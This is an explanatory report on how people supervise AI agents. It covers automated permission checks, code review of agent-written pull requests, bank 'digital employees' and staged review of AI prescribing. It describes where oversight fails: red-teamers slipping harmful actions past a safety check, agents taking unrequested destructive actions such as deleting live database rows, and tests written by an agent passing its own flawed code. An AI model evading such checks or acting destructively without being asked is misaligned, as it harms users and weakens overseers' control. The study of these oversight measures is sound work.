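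The check can block harmless actions as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the check works. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of containing a mistaken block. Gusto's figure would be stronger evidence if someone had counted how many of the blocks were correct. Anthropic also hired outside specialists to attack the check, and they got some harmful actions past it.

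### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in people's actual work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 meant serious damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check.

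These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. To take invented numbers, suppose each mode produced six seriously harmful sessions, and the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the amount of harm was the same. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises manual approval for sensitive work. If people follow that advice, more of the manual sessions will involve systems where a mistake is serious.

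Using a model as the grader adds another uncertainty, because it could make the check's most common error, mistaking a vague instruction for consent. It would then count some unrequested harm as requested, making the automated sessions look safer than they were. The comparison is useful because it concerns real work, which the test with 1,053 people did not, but it is weaker evidence that the check caused the difference.

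### How the check became the default

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* then recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

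The change took longer to reach large companies. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and customers using Claude through other cloud providers, and planned to make it their default within about a month. In late September, Anthropic's documentation still listed manual mode as the default on Enterprise plans. By November 12, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual mode remained the default for non-interactive runs, for agents built with Anthropic's toolkit, and for a configuration designed for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. In early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions in recent versions.

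Firms can still make manual mode their default or turn auto mode off. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in which a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In March it wrote that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Under the new default, users have to remember to switch modes, or their firm has to write a rule that restores the prompt for these actions. The rule is safer, because users may well forget to switch before an action that needs their review.

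Testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so this personal review would have to differ from the prompts they saw to be useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, which would help a reviewer decide where to slow down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks to limit fatigue, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Ordinary approval prompts go to someone who does benefit, the person waiting for the agent to finish.

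### From approving to monitoring

Some users had largely stopped approving individual actions before the automated check existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn was about 45 seconds.

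Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The rise in interruptions gives this conclusion some support, since users who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. Anthropic also argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

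However, users interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and found that in 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. They also have more reason to interrupt when there's no approval prompt where they can refuse an action.

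The figures are even less informative about the turns in which nobody steps in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of work steps alone. Some of those users were no doubt watching and satisfied, but others may not have been watching.

Anthropic's own staff showed the opposite trend. From August to December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic also sees this as good news, because the agent needed less help. That may be right, but if both a rise and a fall in interruptions are signs of healthy supervision, a firm can't judge how well its staff are monitoring by counting them. It could learn more by planting errors in experienced users' sessions and recording how many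 they stop, much as Anthropic did with approval prompts.

People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The drop is partly expected, since approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agent's questions make up for some of the lost involvement. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions draw a person's attention to a particular decision, but only when the agent detects that it is unsure.

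Monitoring takes time as well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have built tools to track the agents' work, so what they notice now depends partly on what those tools show them.

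## How do software teams check the work that agents hand in?

Watching an agent takes time, so software teams do much of their checking after it finishes. The agent submits a pull request, automated tests run on it, and a colleague may read the code before the team merges it into the codebase. Tests and AI reviewers do a growing share of this checking, but both miss many errors.

### One task at Stripe

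Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part post from February 2026, describes the coding agents that the payments company built for its own engineers. As an invented example, suppose an engineer notices during a discussion in the messaging app Slack that an internal report prints dates in the wrong format. Under Stripe's process, the engineer tags the minions app in the discussion, and the agent receives the whole thread and any links in it.

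At Stripe, the agent works on an isolated machine that is ready within ten seconds. The machine holds a copy of Stripe's code but can't reach real user data or production services, so Stripe lets the agent run without approval prompts.

From here the work alternates between the model and ordinary software. The model determines how to correct the dates and writes the code. A fixed program then runs linters, which check for style faults and common mistakes, and another fixed step uploads the change. The model doesn't control these steps, so it can't skip them.

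Stripe next tests the change, using software to select the relevant tests from more than three million. Some failures have an automatic fix. If others remain, the model gets one chance to repair the code, and the tests run again. After the second run, the work goes back to the engineer, because each run takes time and money and Stripe expects little from further attempts.

At Stripe, the engineer looks at the agent's result and can give it more instructions or finish the job by hand. If the code looks good, the engineer opens the pull request and asks a second engineer to review it. By the time of Stripe's second post, the company was merging over 1,300 of these pull requests a week, up from 1,000 at the time of the first, and none contained any code written by a person.

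Stripe's posts don't report how long reviews take, how many of the agents' pull requests reviewers reject, or how many cause a fault after merging. These are serious gaps because the code handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year. Port, a software vendor, lists Stripe's published figures in *Inside the Software Factory*, but the list has only the weekly volume of pull requests, the number of tools and tests, and the cap on test runs. Vo (2026) interviewed a Stripe engineer in late March for *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* and again gave the weekly volume as roughly 1,300.

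Reviews could use up much of the time that agents save. If each review took 15 minutes (a made-up figure for illustration), 1,300 reviews a week would take 325 hours, or the full working time of about eight engineers. The actual review time may be lower, since the agents do best on well-defined jobs such as configuration changes, upgrades to outside software and minor tidying, according to InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly*.

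### What developers do in practice

Stripe's account describes how the process should work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines how developers actually supervise agents. It draws on interviews with 17 developers who used agents regularly, most of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when participants were giving agents fairly small tasks.

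The researchers found four forms of oversight:

- **Setting limits beforehand.** Developers list things the agent must not delete, or keep a file of standing instructions about the project. Some put a lot of time into this and others just used the default settings.
- **Planning together.** The developer and the agent draft a plan and split the job into small parts. One participant wrote the crucial lines of code when the agent's plan kept missing the point.
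- **Watching in real time.** The developer follows the agent's log and can pause or stop it.
- **Reviewing afterwards.** The developer reads the code, tests it and asks for corrections.

Participants rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never looked at its reasoning as it worked. The researchers suspect that small tasks finished too quickly to be worth watching. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Anthropic's usage data had suggested that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, but the participants, who were also experienced, mostly waited for the result.

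That left most of the checking for the final review, which is hard because the developer didn't write the code. One participant spent "quite a bit of time" understanding an agent's code just to change a font size.

An agent that fixes one fault may alter other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction. This can cancel out the benefit of delegating. In the invented example from the first section, a 60-minute task took 5 minutes to explain and 15 to check, and missed errors were expected to take another 12. With two rounds of fixes and a full check after each, checking takes 45 minutes and the total comes to 62. Software can highlight the lines that changed since the last review, but the reviewer still has to work out how those lines affect the rest of the code.

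### Four shortcuts and how they fail

Participants had more code than they could read closely, and they coped by taking shortcuts.

Many developers trusted the plan as a record of what the agent had done. They had often put effort into the plan, and it was much shorter than the code. But an agent can depart from a plan or make a choice that the plan didn't cover. For example, a plan to correct the dates in one report would not show that the agent had edited a date function that payroll also uses.

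Another shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are quick to read and a failure helps locate the problem, but a pass shows only that the code handled the cases tested. If the agent misunderstood the request and then wrote both the code and the tests, the tests can contain the same mistake and the wrong code will pass.

Developers also skimmed the names of functions, the agent's summary of its changes or a diagram they had asked it to draw. Skimming catches visible faults, such as a missing file, but agents' code tends to look fine. Huang (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, found that agents often write new code for something the project can already do, and that reviewers respond more favorably to agents' work than to people's. A duplicate function can be good code, so only someone who knows the rest of the project will realize it shouldn't be there.

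Participants deferred to the agent on subjects they didn't know. One, who had known the programming language Go for about a month, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that "they looked legit". A reviewer with so little experience can spot odd-looking code but not errors that only an experienced Go programmer would recognize. Another participant gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is some evidence that the work is correct, but both agents may misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

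Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything. Interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

### Review inside one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements from inside a company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

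The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting.

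This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures are crude, since the share of reversals can fall just because the total number of pull requests has grown, and neither measure counts faults that nobody has noticed yet.

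AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of a review backlog, although the AI-authored changes may also have been harder in ways the data don't capture.

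### Acceptance, reversals and repairs in public projects

Public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub allow comparisons between agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from people, all from December 2024 to July 2025, and tracked the merged ones for 90 days. The merged shares below are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

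| Author | Merged | Reversed within 90 days of merging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ clearly from people in how often projects reversed their changes, and they differ in opposite directions, so an average for "AI code" would hide the difference. The agents' tasks and projects also differed. Fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from the projects that supplied the human ones. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages attached to later changes in the most-edited file, which misses faulty code that someone rewrote without describing the change as a reversal.

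Acceptance rates are an even weaker measure of quality, because they depend on the kind of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which uses the same 33,596 pull requests, reports that projects merged 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements, but a larger share of documentation changes. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that the median decision took less than an hour for Codex pull requests, 9 hours for Devin's and 13 hours for Copilot's. Some of the quick decisions probably involved little reading, since Kraishan's data contain review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests.

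More recent data are less favorable to agents. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent-written lines were about as likely as human-written ones to change later for any reason, but they were corrected at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. These results are compatible with Kraishan's low reversal rate for Codex, since a team that finds a fault will often fix it and keep the rest of the change.

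Xia and Miller also compared projects by how often they merged code without any review. For every 10 percentage points more code merged unreviewed, agents' code needed about 6% more upkeep relative to people's. This is consistent with review catching errors, but the estimate is imprecise, and projects that skip review may be careless in other ways.

### Is human review of agents' work declining?

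Human review of agents' work has become more common in public projects, whereas He and colleagues found people reviewing a smaller share of changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the 14% usual for people's work.

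Much of that review came from the person who had started the agent. Nobody else looked at 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work gets more independent review than people's if this person counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as the author. Either view is reasonable, since the person didn't write the code but did choose the task and wants it finished. Stripe avoids the problem by asking a second engineer to review the work.

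*Habituation at the Gate* covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents also improved during 2025, and without a measure of code quality, nobody can tell how much of the increase was justified.

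The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as these reviewers gained experience. They were commenting less, so the extra time probably came from work waiting in a queue, not from longer reading.

### A second model as reviewer

Many teams have responded to the backlog by adding an AI reviewer. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, of which 8.8% had an AI review. In most of those cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The first AI review typically arrived within five minutes, far sooner than a person's.

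In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether such a reviewer can do the harder job of catching errors that tests had missed. They collected 90 agent-written changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports and requests. Stricter tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three Claude models then reviewed every change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

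The largest model at high effort did best, accepting 45% of the wrong changes. At low effort it accepted 67%, and the smallest model accepted 78%. The models made the opposite mistake less often, rejecting about 9% of the correct changes across all nine combinations.

If 1,000 changes passed the ordinary tests, about 167 would be wrong by the stricter tests, going by the rate for Django. A reviewer at the best setting would stop 92 of these and let 75 through. At the average false alarm rate, it would also reject about 71 good changes. The share of wrong changes would therefore fall from 17% before review to about 9% of those accepted. That is a useful improvement for a review that cost around nine cents on the largest model, but a team that merged every change the reviewer accepted would still end up with a lot of faulty code.

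Shen develops an AI review product, so bias against AI review is unlikely to explain the poor result. A bigger concern is that some of the labels may be wrong. For 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked, so a reviewer who accepted one of them may have been right. When those 32 changes are excluded, it is no longer clear that extra effort helps.

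AI reviewers can also miss errors that break rules they haven't been told. In the small experiments of *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook errors planted in short programs, such as a mishandled leap year, every time. When the error broke a convention not written down in the code, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the program and the model. Suppose a shop gives free delivery on orders of $100 or more, but the agent's code gives it only above $100. A reviewer who hasn't been told the rule has no reason to object, though a colleague who knows it might notice the mistake.

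Firms sometimes judge AI reviewers by how many of their comments developers mark as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a rate of 73.8% at the company Beko, but points out that closing a comment doesn't necessarily mean repairing the fault. A developer can close a comment because it was mistaken, or just to clear the list. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers far less often than those from human reviewers.

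How a team introduces AI reviewers may also matter. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviews later became more efficient in projects that brought in AI reviewers gradually. Projects that adopted AI reviewers early and used them on over 90% of pull requests had more signs of poor reviewing than before.

### Can good tests replace reading the code?

One participant in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues proposed that people stop reading the code. They would instead take full responsibility for the tests and make sure the tests covered everything the product was meant to do. Any code that passed would be acceptable.

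There is a good case for relying on tests. They check the thousandth change exactly as they check the first, while human reviewers get tired. Reading is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if reviewers approve half of all pull requests without a comment, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied. And a large set of tests is very good at one job, which is catching new changes that break something that used to work.

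Tests good enough to rely on are hard to find. People had screened the SWE-bench Verified tests for fairness, and those tests had received far more attention than most companies' tests get. Yet by Shen and colleagues' count, 18.6% of the 14,446 agent-written changes that passed them failed the stricter tests. Some of those failures were unfair. If the share of disputed failures was the same as in the sample of 55, about 8% of the changes that passed the original tests would still be wrong.

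Tests help least with new features, because the existing tests don't cover them and someone, often the agent, has to write new ones. The research review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that AI-written tests can run and pass while being worse than human-written ones at finding faults. A person therefore has to read the tests, which can be as long as the code. That may still be a better use of an hour than reading the code, since the tests state what the code is supposed to do.

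Reading code can reveal problems that tests miss, such as duplicate functions and security holes. It also teaches people how their own system works. One participant read and approved every line an agent wrote because colleagues relied on the participant's exact knowledge of the code to make decisions in meetings.

Xia and Miller found no clear link between the share of a project's work that went into test files and how much upkeep its agent-written code needed. This is weak evidence against relying on tests, since a project can edit many test files and still have poor tests.

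The right check depends on the change. Upgrading third-party software shouldn't change how a program behaves, so a thorough set of existing tests checks most of what a reviewer would look for. The same is true of much of the routine work that Stripe's agents reportedly do best, though Stripe has a person review all of it. If a change adds new behavior or affects code that handles money or personal data, someone who knows what the software is for should read the tests and the code.

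## How do banks and other firms supervise agents outside software?

Software teams can run thousands of tests on a change before anyone reads it. Payment instructions and contract clauses rarely come with such tests, so banks and other firms rely more on giving agents narrow tasks and having a person review the results. These firms have publicly described their arrangements in some detail, but they rarely report how many errors get through.

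### BNY's digital employees

BNY, formerly Bank of New York Mellon, is an American bank that moves $2.5 trillion a day. It calls a bundle of AI agents with its own login a "digital employee". Microsoft, which sells BNY cloud computing and AI tools, published the fullest account of these digital employees in May 2026. Each one has an avatar, an employee number in the staff directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

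In June 2025, BNY had dozens of digital employees built from two designs, one that fixed security weaknesses in code and one that checked payment instructions, according to Bousquette's *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (2025), a Wall Street Journal report. The total had passed 100 by October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*. In February 2026 it was 134, alongside about 48,100 people, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). Growth then slowed considerably, and the total was over 140 by August, according to Axios' *BNY CEO tells incoming analysts to embrace AI* (2026).

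These totals are a poor guide to how much work the agents do. Each of the first two designs could run as a few dozen copies, and it is unclear whether the later totals count every copy as an employee.

An idea for a new agent has to pass 16 steps of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations before the agent starts work. OpenAI (2025), another of BNY's suppliers, describes some of the groups involved. A data use review board considers each proposal, a release board reviews it again before launch, and a senior council evaluates novel or high-impact uses. After launch, the agent's supervisor and colleagues do the daily checking.

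### How an agent repairs a payment

BNY's payments staff used to make thousands of manual repairs a day to fix missing country codes, malformed addresses and garbled routing details. The bank first tried conventional bots that followed a script through each screen. Rachel Lewis, who runs payment operations, said maintaining the scripts took so much effort that staff were effectively doing two jobs.

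In spring 2025, her team and BNY's engineers built an agent for one of these repairs, correcting the supplier's address on a cross-border payment. If the address says "York" without a clear country, the work goes like this:

1. The agent reads the address on the payment.
2. It uses a mapping service to determine whether this York is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia.
3. It checks the country code.
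4. It submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

BNY kept the agent's task narrow because a misrouted payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer, and an agent with one small job is easier to audit.

The agent that handles clients' questions about payments also leaves the final step to a person. When a fund manager emails to ask why a transfer hasn't settled, the agent judges how urgent the message is, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply. A manager reviews the draft before it goes out. The coding agent writes a patch and passes it to a manager for approval. In Business Chief's *BNY CEO*, chief executive Robin Vince describes an agent doing "three-quarters" of a piece of work and then showing it to the person responsible.

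Microsoft reports that payment checks which used to take five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, but doesn't specify whether that time includes human review. If it includes review, the reviewer has only seconds to decide which York the supplier is in, and probably accepts the agent's answer without looking it up. Otherwise, review time reduces the savings. Two minutes of review, for example, would bring the total to about two and a half minutes.

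Microsoft also reports that open investigations in payments fell by nearly 80%. This measures the backlog, which depends on how fast staff close cases as well as on how many arise. For example, a hypothetical bank that gets 1,000 new cases a day and takes five days to close each one has 5,000 open at any time. If it closes each in one day, it has 1,000 open, 80% fewer, even though just as many payments went wrong. Clients benefit from faster answers, but the smaller backlog isn't evidence that the agents make fewer mistakes than people did.

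### Why each copy works in one team

BNY's chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, told Bousquette that the bank assigns each copy of an agent to a single team so that no copy has broad access to the bank's information. An attacker who takes over one payments team's copy should be able to reach only the records that copy can open.

The limit also means that an agent that traces an error to another team's records can't investigate it there, so a person has to take over. In mid-2025, BNY planned to give its agents email and access to Microsoft Teams so they could contact their managers about problems they couldn't solve.

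Other banks were less sure about treating agents this way. Derek Waldron, chief analytics officer at JPMorgan Chase, told Bousquette it was an open question how much access to give an agent, and that banks would have to decide case by case.

BNY also logs each action a digital employee takes and the rationale for it, according to Michael Demissie, the bank's head of applied AI, in Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*. These logs can help a supervisor trace a known error, but they are less useful for finding errors because a model can give a plausible reason for a wrong action.

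### What the performance review measures

BNY's managers evaluate digital employees in a way that Vince compared to a performance review. In *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026), he says a human manager is responsible for training the agent and for "quality control". Managers watch a live dashboard that shows how much work the agent has processed, how long it took, which transactions it missed and whether reviewers approved the results.

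The approval figures are the dashboard's main evidence about whether completed work was right, but they measure whether the reviewer agreed with the agent. If a reviewer approves a payment to the wrong York, the agent's score improves. Reviewers also sent back some of the payments agent's correct work because they were used to doing the job differently. Microsoft describes the remedy as "coaching, recalibration, retraining", which doesn't make clear whether the team changed the agent or the reviewers' habits.

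A better test would be to have a second person repair a random sample of the same payments without seeing the agent's answers. The manager could then compare the two sets of results and investigate any differences. This would take five or six minutes for each sampled payment.

### What BNY has not published

Public accounts of BNY's agents don't report how many payments the agents repaired incorrectly, how often reviewers changed the agents' work, or how long they spent reviewing it. Without the error rate, even the share of payments that reviewers changed would be hard to interpret, as approval rates for coding agents are.

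It's also unclear from the accounts who does most of the reviewing. Lewis oversees nine digital employees and thousands of people (Picker and Shah, 2026, *Digital employees, AI bootcamps*, CNBC). She can't check thousands of payments a day herself, so members of her teams presumably do it.

Most of the detail comes from BNY's executives or from companies that work with the bank. Microsoft and OpenAI sell it technology, and Forrester, a research firm, worked with it for months before publishing a case study. The press reports rely heavily on interviews with the same executives. Coverage from late 2026 adds little about results. For example, PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (October 2026) repeats the nearly 80% fall in open investigations and draws on Microsoft's May case study.

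### Trading, benefits, contracts and client email

Other banks describe human approval as the main limit on their agents. Almazora reports that agents at UBS can execute trades and transfer money once a financial adviser has approved the transaction. Morgan Stanley says its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. Goldman Sachs has worked with Anthropic on agents that do the accounting for trades and vet new clients, but in February it described the time it hoped to save rather than measured results.

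Willis Towers Watson (WTW), an insurance broker and consultancy, uses agents to send employees' health plan choices to the outside companies that set up the coverage. The agents now do this with 160 such companies for more than 20 clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Run WTW’s Benefits Machine. Humans Still Sign Off* (2026). Human analysts make the final decision on who is eligible and what coverage they get.

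WTW reports saving tens of thousands of staff hours, which is hard to assess without an error rate. It serves 12 million employees, dependents and retirees, though not all of them through the agents. If the agents handle anywhere near that many people, analysts probably decide disputed or unusual cases and don't read every enrollment. An error in an ordinary enrollment might then go unnoticed until the employee files a medical claim.

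BNY's legal department uses an AI tool to review supplier contracts. The tool compares each contract with the bank's preferred practice, according to BNY's *AI In the Next Phase*. OpenAI reports that it cut review time from four hours to one, across more than 3,000 contracts a year. That would save at least 9,000 hours a year, or roughly the work of five lawyers. A lawyer presumably spends the remaining hour checking the tool's work, but OpenAI doesn't report how many clauses the tool misses. A missed clause might do no harm until a dispute years later.

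In customer service, Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026). The number comes from Anthropic and doesn't show whether Claude sorts the emails, drafts replies or sends them. The amount of checking staff would need to do depends heavily on which it is. If Claude drafted a reply to every email and staff spent 30 seconds checking each one, they would need 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If Claude only sorted the emails, staff would still read them to answer them, and would notice many of its mistakes without a separate check.

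The published results for benefits, contracts and client email are all amounts of work or time saved. None of the three accounts reports an error rate or a later decision to return work to people.

### Reducing review in stages

A firm doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything forever and trusting an agent from the first day. Utah has set a schedule for reducing review as an AI system builds up a record. On October 5, 2026, it launched a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

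- **Patients 1 to 100.** A physician approves every prescription.
- **Patients 101 to 500.** The AI issues the prescriptions, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
- **Later patients.** A physician checks a weekly sample.

During the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. From the 101st patient on, a physician can correct an error only after the patient gets the prescription, and the patient may already have started the treatment. After the 500th patient, physicians may never see most errors.

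Nolla's AI is always limited to a short list of topical treatments, which patients apply to the skin. This protects the patients whose prescriptions nobody checks, because even a bad choice would be a treatment from that list. BNY similarly restricts its payments agent, which can correct an address but cannot decide whether the bank releases the money.

The pilot runs for 12 months from launch under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement gives Nolla temporary relief from certain state rules and states that this is not an endorsement of the company's AI. Patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under any law the agreement doesn't waive.

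### What 100 patients can show

A run of good results is weaker evidence of an AI's reliability than it seems. If the AI writes a wrong prescription with probability *p* for each patient, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a true error rate of 1%, even a physician who catches every error has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of finding none among the first 100 patients.

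| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 cases | Chance of no errors in 500 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | below 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 2,995 |

Reviewing the first 100 patients is enough to detect an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, but an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time will usually make no errors even in 500. When a reviewer finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate, with 95% confidence. The rate is probably below 3% after 100 cases without an error, and below 0.6% after 500.

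These figures assume that the physician catches every error. If physicians catch only half, a system with a 1% error rate has a 61% chance of getting through the first 100 patients with no recorded errors. Reviewers who see few errors may also become less attentive, as software reviewers appear to, and would then catch an even smaller share of them.

The weekly sample has a different purpose, which is to detect changes in the AI's error rate. Suppose a physician checks a hypothetical 20 cases a week, and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. The chance that the physician's sample contains no errors is 36% after one week and about 5% after three, so by then the physician would very probably have seen at least one. But if the AI treats 1,000 patients a week, about 150 people would have received a wrong prescription in those three weeks. A single error in the sample also wouldn't be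 enough to show that the rate had risen, because even at 1%, 60 cases have a 45% chance of containing at least one.

Returning to full review after every major update would catch such a change sooner.

### Renewals and the limits of sampling

Utah had already tried a staged scheme with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. A physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore. Counting each class separately is sensible, since an AI that renews blood pressure drugs well may do worse with antidepressants. If the AI makes errors in 1% of cases, a check of 250 has about an 8% chance of finding none, compared with 37% for a check of Nolla's first 100.

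Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Its error rate could differ from 1%, because two good physicians can disagree and a plan that matches a physician's can still be wrong. If 1% of renewals were wrong, 10,000 renewals would include 100 errors, and a random 10% sample would contain about ten of them. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but no reviewer would see the errors affecting the other 90 or so patients. A firm can use random sampling to judge whether an agent is good enough to keep using, but sampling can't replace checking each case where a single error would be serious.

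In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state replied the next day. Less than six months later, it launched the acne pilot, which extended AI prescribing from renewals to new prescriptions.

The same arithmetic could help a bank decide how much review its agents need. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one payment repair in 10,000 is wrong, BNY would need about 30,000 carefully checked repairs without an error. Assuming 3,000 repairs a day, BNY would handle that many in ten days, but checking them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. This is expensive, but a bank has to do it only once for each version of the agent, and could then base any reduction in review on a measured error rate.

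## Who supervises agents well, and how many can one person handle?

Checking 30,000 payment repairs requires people who can recognize a wrong one, and enough people that nobody has to rush. Knowing the work seems to help supervisors more than practice with agents does, and how many agents one person can handle depends heavily on how long a proper check takes.

### Knowing the work

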